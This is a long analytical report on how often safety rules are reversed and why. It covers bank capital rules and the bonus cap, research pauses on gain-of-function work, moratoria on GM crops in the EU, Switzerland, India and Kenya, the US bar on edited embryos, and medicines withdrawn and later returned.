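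Barr's proposal of July 2023 would have completed Basel III, a set of international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Bankers called this last part the "endgame". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports the Fed's estimate that the proposal would have raised the affected banks' core capital requirements by 16% in total. Banks lobbied against it and bought television advertisements. In September 2024 Barr outlined a version with a 9% increase for the largest banks. The two figures cover different groups of banks, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact size of the cut.

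The agencies never adopted either version. In March 2026 the Fed and two other regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which favours the change. Large banks were still pressing for further changes in June (The News International, *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). On 1 December Bowman told Congress she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

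The endgame never took effect, so cutting it back does not count as a reversal. Any count of reversals misses rules that an industry stops before they are adopted, so a country where this happened often would appear to have very durable rules.

Regulators did loosen two existing restrictions in 2025. One was an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, which they had adopted in 2014 and cut in November 2025. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of how risky those assets are, so a bank needs as much capital for a US government bond as for a loan of the same size to a casino. The cut lowered capital requirements by less than 2% for the parent companies but by more than a quarter for their banking subsidiaries. The regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from dealing in government bonds, and they had real evidence of harm because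 that market had seized up in March 2020. Barr opposed the proposal because he thought it went too far.

The other restriction was the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending, which means loans to companies that already carry heavy debts. The guidance discouraged banks from lending when a borrower's total debt would exceed about six times its yearly earnings. Enforcement faded long before the guidance was withdrawn. By 2018 the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was telling bankers that the guidance did not bind them. That office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew it in December 2025, arguing that it had pushed such loans to lenders outside the banking system. The loans did move, but the move did not reduce the risk to those who now hold them.

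The loosening continued in September 2026, when the Fed voted 6–1 to average banks' stress-test results over two years and to invite comment on the test scenarios each year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

### The British cap on bankers' bonuses

From 2014, European Union law limited a banker's bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The cap was meant to discourage reckless risks by giving bankers less to gain from them. The British government opposed it from the start and sued in 2013 to overturn it, but dropped the case the next year after an adviser to the EU's highest court rejected its arguments.

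After leaving the EU, Britain could decide for itself whether to keep the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister, announced that the cap would end, as part of a tax-cutting budget that alarmed bond investors and helped bring down the government. His successors cancelled nearly all of the tax cuts but still removed the cap, on 31 October 2023. The opposition Labour Party said it would not bring the cap back.

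British regulators reasonably argued that banks had responded to the cap on bankers' bonuses by raising salaries, which are hard to cut in a bad year or claw back after a scandal. But officials had predicted this from the start, and the government's stated aim was to make London more attractive to banks, so the case is mixed. The biggest change since 2013 was that Britain had left the EU and could decide for itself. In the EU, where the power to decide did not change hands, the cap is still in force.

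### The theory of the regulatory cycle

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks this sort of erosion is normal and calls it the "regulatory sine curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a summary of his argument published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he says that a politician uses a crisis to pass a reform, regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

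Coffee's explanation is that preventing systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down the whole financial system, is "a political orphan". Investors' usual representatives will fight for rules against fraud, but they may side with the banks on systemic risk because curbing it can reduce lending and jobs. In 2018 he wrote that American policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012 (Coffee, 2018), though he thought Europe was better insulated.

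Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, looked for the same pattern over a much longer period. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) examined ten booms that ended in crashes: the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the British crisis of 1825, the American crashes of 1929, 2000 and 2008, and the crises in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Ireland and Spain. In nearly all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Incumbent politicians or parties lost power after all but one of the crashes.

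The oldest case is the Bubble Act, which Parliament passed in June 1720 and which required new joint-stock companies to get its approval. The South Sea Company, whose shares were soaring, had pushed for the Act to stop rivals from competing for investors' money. The Act continued to restrain new companies after the crash and stayed in force for 105 years. During the next great boom, some officials wanted to enforce it more strictly. Members of Parliament who had invested in the new companies resisted, and Parliament repealed the Act in June 1825. A panic began that autumn, and by the end of 1826 nearly a tenth of English banks had failed.

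The later cases fit the pattern less neatly. Irish governments openly promised "light-touch" regulation while spending on the regulator's staff rose, so a larger budget did not mean stricter supervision. In Spain, politicians sat on the boards of savings banks that were financing a building boom. Japan's Ministry of Finance lost staff while share and land prices climbed. Sweden fits least well, because it deregulated its banks but supervision did not weaken. Dagher attributes this to strong governance and low corruption.

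Dagher also used World Bank surveys to compare changes in countries' bank rules, and found that countries whose crises had cost the public more tended to tighten their rules further. This may help explain why Congress passed no major banking law after SVB failed. The government protected every depositor, banks repaid the insurance fund through a special charge, and few voters lost anything.

Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, built a model in which elections alone can produce the cycle, though lobbying may speed it up. When voters are polarised and some politicians are incompetent, competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters that they are competent.

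Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, instead faults the original law, tracing the high costs of implementing Dodd-Frank to its political origins. On her view, some later loosening repairs a bad law, while Coffee sees the loss of a good one. Both would expect the cycle, so its occurrence doesn't show which of them is right. Dagher declines to judge how much regulation is best and gives examples of both knee-jerk rules and reckless deregulation.

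### How well the theory fits

Most of the loosening described above happened in good times, as Coffee and Dagher would expect.

| Rule | Adopted | Loosened | Economic conditions | Type of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of banking and securities | 1933 | 1987–1999 | Mostly boom | Full by 1999, mixed |
| Swaps push-out | 2010 | 2014 | Recovery | Full, under pressure |
| $50 billion threshold | 2010 | 2018 | Boom | Partial, mixed |
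| British bonus cap | 2014 | 2023 | Stagnation and high inflation | Full, mixed |
| Extra leverage buffer | 2014 | 2025 | Rising share prices | Partial, mixed |
| Leveraged-lending guidance | 2013 | 2025 | Rising share prices | Full at two agencies, mixed |

This is weaker support than it looks. American share prices rise in roughly three years out of four, so a repeal on a random date would usually fall in a year when prices rose. Britain removed its cap during a slump. Dagher wrote in January 2018 that the United States was entering a deregulatory phase, and Congress raised the supervision threshold four months later. But this was not difficult to forecast, because the House of Representatives had passed a much broader bill before that January.

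A bigger problem is that the theory is little help in predicting how long the next rule will last. It fits both the push-out rule, which lasted four years, and the separation of banking from securities, which lasted 66 years and through several booms. Dagher also selected famous crashes and looked backwards. He left out booms that ended quietly and did not follow every post-crisis rule to see how many survived. He rightly claims only that such rules "do not always survive the following boom". Calculating a survival rate would require a full list of rules, including those nobody has ever tried to repeal.

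### The rules that lasted

Some rules made in a crisis have lasted for generations. Companies that sell shares to the American public still have to disclose their finances under laws passed in 1933 and 1934, although Congress exempted smaller firms from some of the requirements in 2012. Investors support disclosure because they want the information, and honest companies support it because they gain from being easier to trust.

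The Fed relaxed its standards for smaller banks in 2019 but kept the stricter ones for the eight largest American banks. The regional banks had argued that they were nothing like the largest banks, so they had no reason to ask for relief on their behalf. The largest banks have since won relief of their own, including the 2025 cut to the leverage buffer.

Deposit insurance is the clearest example of a financial safety rule that has survived. Congress created it in the same 1933 Act that separated banking from securities, despite opposition from the American Bankers Association. From January 1934, it covered depositors for up to $2,500 if their bank failed. Congress has raised the limit repeatedly, and it has been $250,000 since 2008. The insurance even survived its worst failure, when the separate fund for savings and loan associations went bankrupt in the 1980s. Congress abolished that fund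 in 1989 but moved the guarantee to the FDIC.

Several things protect deposit insurance from repeal. Tens of millions of voters would knowingly lose a protection they already have. Most of the banking industry, which once opposed it, now supports it. Small banks wanted it in the 1930s and still need it, because without it nervous customers would move their money to the biggest banks. Even a serious proposal to abolish it would be dangerous, since depositors would have reason to withdraw their money before the guarantee ended. Repealing the push-out rule posed no such immediate danger.

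Deposit insurance is weak evidence that safety restrictions can last, because it is mostly a benefit. The restrictions in the 1933 Act didn't last as long. Congress phased out the Fed's caps on savings interest in the 1980s and ended the separation of banking from securities in 1999. Deposit insurance outlasted both, and federal officials extended it under pressure when SVB failed, covering all of the bank's deposits even though about 94% were uninsured.

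Even within deposit insurance, the burden on banks has eased in good times. Banks pay premiums into the insurance fund, and it would make sense to collect them in good years, when few banks fail. But under the rules of the time, banks with good ratings paid nothing once the fund reached a target size, so most banks paid no premiums between 1996 and 2006. The fund was in deficit by the end of 2009.

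## Why have pauses on risky biological research and gene-modified crops been lifted or kept?

Unlike most banking laws, halts in biology often state what would have to happen before they could safely be lifted. Scientists and ministers have stopped work until they could hold a meeting, finish a review or write new rules. The research pauses before 2025 ended within about three years, and the work resumed under supervision. Halts on genetically modified (GM) crops have had more varied outcomes, and those in India and Switzerland have lasted more than fifteen years.

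### The 1974 pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria, relatives of those in the human gut, could carry new hazards out of the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with this "recombinant" DNA. One would have given bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, and the other would have used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

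The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They had little new data on the danger, but they could now manage it by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The work was therefore reinstated with restrictions and on the basis of evidence, though the evidence was thin and the people weighing it wanted to get back to work.

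The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for its grantees in June 1976. It began to loosen them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. By then, a 1977 workshop had concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic germ by accident, and years of work had caused no known illness.

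There was also pressure from companies that hoped to sell insulin made with the technique, and from scientists who lobbied against bills in Congress that would have made the restrictions law. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists framed the question too narrowly, asking whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic and paying less attention to laboratory workers and other organisms. But people with less at stake reached a similar conclusion. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The NIH appears to have loosened its guidelines mainly because of the evidence.

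NIH considered making the guidelines voluntary in the early 1980s but kept them mandatory for its grantees. In August 2026, it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, 2026).

### The bird-flu pause

In 2011 research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals publishing the studies to withhold key details. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 more transmissible, to give governments time to discuss the research.

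In March 2012 the advisory board dropped its objection to publication after seeing revised papers and hearing from Fouchier that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The researchers ended the pause after a year, on 23 January 2013, but only for countries that had settled their safety conditions. Scientists with American funding had to wait until February, when the US health department introduced an extra review for proposals to do this research.

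This was another restricted reinstatement, but the reason for it is unclear. Fouchier's clarification made one virus look less deadly than people had feared, but it did not show that this kind of research was safe. The researchers mainly argued that governments had now had time to respond and that the work could help the world prepare for a pandemic. There is no record of anyone threatening them. But they had halted their own work and had an obvious interest in resuming it, so we can't conclude much from the lack of an outside demand.

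### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out flu samples contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. None of these accidents involved efforts to make a virus more dangerous, but they made it harder to trust even the best laboratories to avoid mistakes.

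On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives germs new abilities. The halt covered projects that might make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or better at spreading through the air. The White House asked scientists with existing grants to stop the work voluntarily.

Agencies could exempt work they considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH halted 21 projects but let 10 resume during the pause, five on flu and five on MERS. A count based only on the pause's official start and end dates would miss this partial reversal.

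During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. In May 2016, the biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small share of this research was dangerous enough to need more oversight. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after a little over three years, when the health department created a panel to review the most worrying proposals before they were funded.

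Most of the halted research was allowed to resume, with restrictions, on the basis of evidence. The board still considered a small share of it dangerous, and nobody had shown that this danger had shrunk. The new safeguard for that work was the panel, which examined only three projects in its first several years. Scientists had also complained loudly about the pause, so the case is a mix of evidence and pressure.

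### From review to prohibition

The next changes made the rules stricter. The COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident, increased demand for tighter control, and in May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that universities had already prepared for the policy when, on 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to suspend projects that might qualify. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

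The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes may go ahead after an independent board reviews it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years.

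The July policy replaced the 2024 policy and three older ones. The 2025 suspension remains in force at each agency until that agency has issued its own guidance and the new review system exists. One passage of the U.S. Government policy sets a deadline of 120 days for the guidance, and another sets 180. The guidance is therefore due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Huxiu reports that the 40 projects remain suspended.

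None of this counts as a reversal, because each step added restrictions. But the new ban may not last. The White House wrote it without Congress, so a later president could withdraw it the same way. Only a new law could extend it to all privately funded work. Officials could also loosen the ban without changing its text. The same seven outcomes define both the banned research and the research that needs only a review, so much depends on whether an agency judges a risk to be "substantial".

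Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told Huxiu's source that the policy on gain-of-function research could turn out too permissive or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The halted tuberculosis projects are a good example for these critics because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. If agencies let those projects resume for that reason, the reversal would be based on evidence.

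### Four halts on modified crops

More people have a reason to defend or attack a crop ban than a research pause, because a ban affects farmers, food companies, foreign exporters and consumers, while a pause affects a few laboratories.

| Place | Start | What was supposed to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1998–99 | New rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals resumed in 2004 |
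| Switzerland | 2005 | A fixed date | Extended five times, now to the end of 2030 |
| India (one crop) | 2010 | Studies that satisfy the public and professionals | Still in force |
| Kenya | 2012 | A review of the health evidence | Lifted in 2022, but courts have blocked the lifting |

The EU paused approvals of new GM crops without formally adopting a moratorium. It approved its last GM crops under the old system in 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU adopted the new rules that September, and in May 2004 it approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import.

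Before the WTO panel, the EU's lawyers denied that there had been a moratorium. The panel ruled in 2006 that there had been one and that it had caused "undue delay" in approvals, but it did not decide whether GM food was safe. The complaint probably added urgency to ending the halt, but the European Commission had already proposed the labelling rules in 2001, two years before the complaint, and those rules met the condition that the five governments had set. The case is a restricted reinstatement with mixed causes. It changed European farming very little, because many governments continued to ban the growing of GM crops in their own countries.

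A bigger change came on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament approved looser rules for plants bred with newer techniques such as gene editing (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from the GM rules (Schuller, *Gentech*, 2026). Their seed bags must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and a permit. Seed companies welcomed the change as science-based, while opponents complained that over 90% of GM plants would go unregulated. This partial reversal is again a mixed one, because the comparison with conventional breeding is a real argument about danger but not a reason to remove the label from food.

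### Kenya's ban and the courts

Kenya's cabinet banned the import and open cultivation of GM crops on 8 November 2012, a few weeks after a French team reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later. The ban was to last until the government had reviewed the evidence on human health, according to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). A task force submitted its report in 2014, but no government has published it.

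The ban stayed in place for another eight years, until Kenya's cabinet lifted it on 3 October 2022, citing the task force's report. That report had already existed under the previous president, but there was now a severe drought, and William Ruto had taken office three weeks earlier. The cabinet added no new safeguards, because the country's biosafety law dated from 2009. The timing suggests that the food shortage mattered more than the evidence. Outsiders cannot read the report or see who was demanding the change, so "mixed" is the safest label for this reversal.

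At least four lawsuits followed, and by mid-December 2022 the High Court had suspended the decision. Another court ruled on a separate challenge in October 2023, and the government's side took its judgment as proof that Kenya's biosafety system was sound. In November 2024 the High Court dismissed the remaining cases because, it held, this judgment had already settled the matter. The dismissal ended the suspension. OFI Magazine's *Kenya's Court of Appeal issues injunction on genetically engineered products* reported that feed and seed companies then began preparing to import. On 7 March 2025, the Court of Appeal suspended the decision again.

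The appeal judges reasoned that GM crops reproduce and cross with other varieties, so a few months of planting could make a later ruling against the crops useless. They also thought that "a couple of months" of further delay would do little harm while the court sped up the appeal. They did not rule on whether GM food was dangerous. Eighteen months later the block was still in place. Wandile Sihlobo wrote in allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026) that another drought had left Kenya needing to import about two million tonnes of maize, half its annual needs, and that it might be unable to buy from South Africa, where most maize is GM.

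Kenya's courts have been able to block the cabinet's decision on GM crops. Critics of the crops failed to persuade the president, but to hold up the decision they only had to persuade three judges that their case deserved a hearing.

### India's halt on Bt brinjal

Bt brinjal is an aubergine, known in India as brinjal, with a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. India's regulator cleared it for cultivation on 14 October 2009, and it would have been the country's first GM food crop. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, published the expert report behind the approval and held public meetings in seven cities. Thirteen states refused to allow the crop, Business Standard reported, but the agriculture minister, Sharad Pawar, openly supported it.

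Ramesh overruled the regulator on 9 February 2010. According to Misra's *Moratorium on Bt brinjal*, he pointed out that scientists did not agree on how to test the crop's safety. He told the Parliament of India that the moratorium would last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals".

It's hard to see how anyone could meet that condition, because it doesn't specify a study or who would decide whether the public was satisfied. According to *India says no for now to first GM vegetable*, Ramesh described the moratorium as a chance to set up an independent regulator with its own safety testing. But the bill to create that regulator lapsed in 2014. Bangladesh approved the same crop in 2013, and a randomised trial there found that farmers who grew it used less pesticide and harvested more. The trial is useful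 evidence about farming, but opponents can fairly say it doesn't settle the long-term effects on health.

Critics have argued from the start that the moratorium lacked a scientific basis, as Technology Networks summarises. If they are right, political pressure can impose a pause as well as lift one. The moratorium's long life is not evidence that the crop is dangerous, because politicians risk little by leaving it in place. To lift it, a minister would have to announce that the public was now satisfied, which would immediately anger opponents. A panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops in February 2026, but the government was still undecided in December, as *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) reported.

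### Switzerland's repeated extensions

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops on 27 November 2005. The moratorium exempted research so that scientists could study the risks before it expired. In 2012, a national research programme reported finding no harm to health or the environment from GM plants, but parliament extended the moratorium the next year.

Switzerland's moratorium on growing GM crops was never based on safety alone. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), its case for a fourth extension, parliament had justified earlier extensions by the public's dislike of GM food and the value to Swiss farmers of a "GM-free" reputation. In 2017 parliament also rejected a plan for separate GM zones and cancelled the government's duty to write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side. This made the moratorium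 harder to end later, because there was still no system to replace it.

When the government consulted on the fourth extension of the moratorium, 80% of respondents supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied, most farming and food organisations, and consumer and environmental groups. The government's expert committee on biological safety opposed it. Several research bodies declined to take a side, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would predict this alliance between farmers protecting a brand and people who object to the technology. The alliance also makes the moratorium a doubtful example of a durable safety decision, since its supporters could still want to keep it even if they lost the argument about danger.

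Swiss legislators easily passed the fifth extension of the moratorium on gene-modified crops in 2025. In March, the lower house voted 153 to 42 to continue it to the end of 2030, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Swissinfo reported that the upper house agreed with no votes against. Legislators had first proposed two more years, but the government asked for five. The business federation economiesuisse, in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025), objected that this would delay useful new breeding methods.

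The greatest threat to the Swiss moratorium may now come from the EU. Switzerland buys much of its seed there, and standard tests can't show whether a breeder made a small genetic change by gene editing or by conventional means. Once European farmers can freely grow plants with such edits, Swiss inspectors may be unable to keep them out, and the moratorium could become much less effective even if parliament never votes to change it.

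### The American bar on edited embryos

The United States also renews a biological restriction every year. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the annual law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must permit any trial of a new treatment. The clause bars the FDA from considering any application for research that would create or modify a human embryo with genetic changes its descendants could inherit. A trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects. The clause treats a barred application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

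The embryo clause would lapse if Congress left it out of the annual spending law, but Congress has renewed it every year. It came closest to ending in 2019, when a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft and the full committee restored it within weeks. Being in a spending law protects the clause because few members would hold up the budget to remove it, although Congress used the same kind of law to repeal most of the swaps push-out rule.

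The clause has also had weak opponents. When a regulator halts a medicine, a company often has a finished product at stake, but no company has a finished product that this clause blocks. Scientists mostly agree that embryo editing isn't yet safe enough to try, and the Chinese researcher He Jiankui strengthened that view in 2018 when he announced the birth of edited twins and was almost universally condemned. The clause hasn't been reversed, so it is a censored case, meaning that we don't yet know how long it will last. So far the evidence has mostly supported it.

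The clause also blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement, and the evidence is less favourable to that part of it. The technique combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor so that a mother does not pass on certain serious diseases. Britain legalised it in 2015, and doctors there reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after its use. Congress could exempt the technique and keep the ban on editing, which would be a partial reversal based on evidence. But few families would benefit, and legislators who oppose embryo research would probably resist.

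## When a medicine is halted for safety, how often does it come back?

Medicines withdrawn from the market for safety reasons rarely return, but a few well-known ones were back within two years, usually with restrictions. A halted medicine, unlike embryo editing, already has patients, and some of them want it back.

### How many return

Nobody seems to have followed every medicine halted for safety to see whether it came back. The largest study of withdrawals, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), has roughly the list this would require. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites and reference books for prescription medicines that any country had withdrawn since 1950 over suspected adverse reactions. The study includes medicines that later returned but does not count how many did,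 so it does not show how often withdrawn medicines come back.

It does give reasons to expect some reversals. For 71% of the products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which describe patients who fell ill after taking a drug but can't prove that the drug caused the illness. Case reports were the best evidence for only 9 of the 26 products launched from 2000 onwards. Of the 462 products, only 43 left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country.

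Drugs removed from the US market rarely return. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found 166 drugs that were removed between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88 and the FDA withdrew 78. The review names four that came back, or about 2.4%.

That figure is a poor guide to how often safety halts end. Many of the 88 discontinued drugs were dropped because they had stopped selling, so nobody wanted them back. It is also unclear whether the 166 include the four drugs that came back. Most importantly, Bindel and Seifert started largely from lists of withdrawn drugs and checked whether each was still approved, which can easily miss a drug that disappeared for a few months. Their four don't include natalizumab or ponatinib, two of the best-known drugs to return.

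| Medicine and original use | Halted | Returned | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxylamine, morning sickness | 1983 | 2013 | Much the same use |
| Fenfluramine, obesity | 1997 | 2020 | Severe epilepsy only, with heart scans |
| Alosetron, irritable bowel syndrome | November 2000 | June 2002 | Severe cases in women |
| Natalizumab, multiple sclerosis | February 2005 | June 2006 | Registered doctors and patients |
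| Tegaserod, irritable bowel syndrome | 2007 | 2019 | Women under 65 without heart disease |
| Ponatinib, leukaemia | October 2013 | December 2013 | Patients with no suitable alternative |
| Elevidys, muscular dystrophy | July 2025 | July 2025 | Patients who can walk |

Doxylamine is the clearest reversal on evidence. Its maker stopped selling it for morning sickness because of lawsuits over birth defects, and research later showed that it did not cause them. Even so, it took thirty years to return. (Bindel and Seifert date fenfluramine's return to 2024, but the FDA approved it for epilepsy in June 2020.)

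Few medicines are withdrawn for safety reasons, so even a perfect count would be small. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 19 of the 528 new substances Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 had since been withdrawn for safety reasons. Clinical holds, which are FDA orders stopping a trial, are more common but harder to study. The FDA generally can't reveal that a trial is on hold unless the company has made the trial public, so outsiders mostly learn of the holds that companies choose to announce.

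### Three medicines that patients wanted back

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome, which can be miserable but isn't fatal. The FDA approved it for women in February 2000. By November the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases, including 49 of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. Three patients had died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug after it and the FDA could not agree on how to manage the risk.

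Thousands of patients then wrote to the FDA, many of them saying that nothing else had let them leave the house. The drug came back in June 2002 at half the starting dose, for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had not helped. Doctors had to enrol and declare themselves qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. The FDA's advisers had wanted tougher checks on the doctors, and critics accused the agency of giving in. The letters contained new information about how much the drug helped, but not about how dangerous it was. The case is mixed because restricting the drug to severe cases was a real safeguard, but it came after patients had demanded the drug back.

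The return of natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, was based on better evidence. Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because two trial patients had developed a rare brain infection called PML. Investigators soon found a third case, and two of the three patients died. Researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, found no further cases, and put the risk at roughly one in a thousand. Patients with multiple sclerosis told an FDA advisory panel in March 2006 that they would accept such a risk, and the panel voted unanimously to recommend the drug's return. When it came back, only registered doctors and infusion centres could give it. Patients had to enrol and have regular check-ups, and could not combine it with the other drug that the first two patients had been taking.

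Ponatinib, sold as Iclusig, was by far the most dangerous of the three. About 24% of patients in one trial, and about 48% in an earlier and longer one, had serious problems with blocked blood vessels, such as heart attacks and strokes. Its maker, Ariad, stopped selling it on 31 October 2013 at the FDA's request. But some patients had a mutation that made their leukaemia resistant to every similar drug, and they and their doctors pressed for access. The FDA allowed emergency treatment of individual patients during the halt. After seven weeks it let sales resume for patients who had the mutation or for whom no similar drug was suitable, with a stronger warning and a requirement to study lower doses.

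Ponatinib, the most dangerous of these drugs, came back soonest, after seven weeks. Nobody had learned in that time that it was safer than it looked, but the FDA could limit it to people whose leukaemia was a greater danger than the drug. Bindel and Seifert make the general point that regulators may accept more risk when a disease is life-threatening and patients have few alternatives.

### Why Vioxx stayed away

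Patients taking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had plenty of alternatives. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken it, so even a small added risk meant many heart attacks.

The FDA did not prevent Vioxx's return. In February 2005 the agency's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could be sold, and Merck said it would consider bringing it back. Merck never did. It was facing thousands of lawsuits, most of which it settled in 2007 for $4.85 billion, and a relaunch would have brought more. Vioxx is therefore weak evidence that regulators can make a safety decision last, because Merck had good commercial reasons to keep it off the market. A small company, Tremeau, has since tried to develop rofecoxib, the drug in Vioxx, for joint pain in people with haemophilia,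 who can't safely take many other painkillers. If it succeeds, the drug will return much as fenfluramine did, for a different and much smaller group of patients.

### Ten days in July

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually lose their muscle and die young. Elevidys, a one-time treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the protein they lack. The FDA first approved it in 2023 against the recommendations of some of its own scientists, who doubted that it worked, and a year later extended the approval to patients who could no longer walk, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).

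Two teenage boys died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. The company announced the first death in March 2025 and the second in June, then stopped supplying the drug to patients who, like both boys, couldn't walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta reported his death to the FDA on 20 June, but the public learned of it only on 17 July, through the media, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Earlier that week, Sarepta had announced a new warning for Elevidys and said it was laying off a third of its staff, but hadn't mentioned his death.

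On Friday 18 July the FDA ordered a hold on Sarepta's trials for the man's type of muscular dystrophy and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying that its own review had found no new danger to patients who could still walk, and that the man had received a different dose of a product made by a different process. Its shares fell by more than 35% that day. On Monday it gave in and told families in a letter that shipments would stop at the end of the next day. Sarepta (2025) called the pause voluntary and temporary. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company cited the need for a good working relationship with the FDA.

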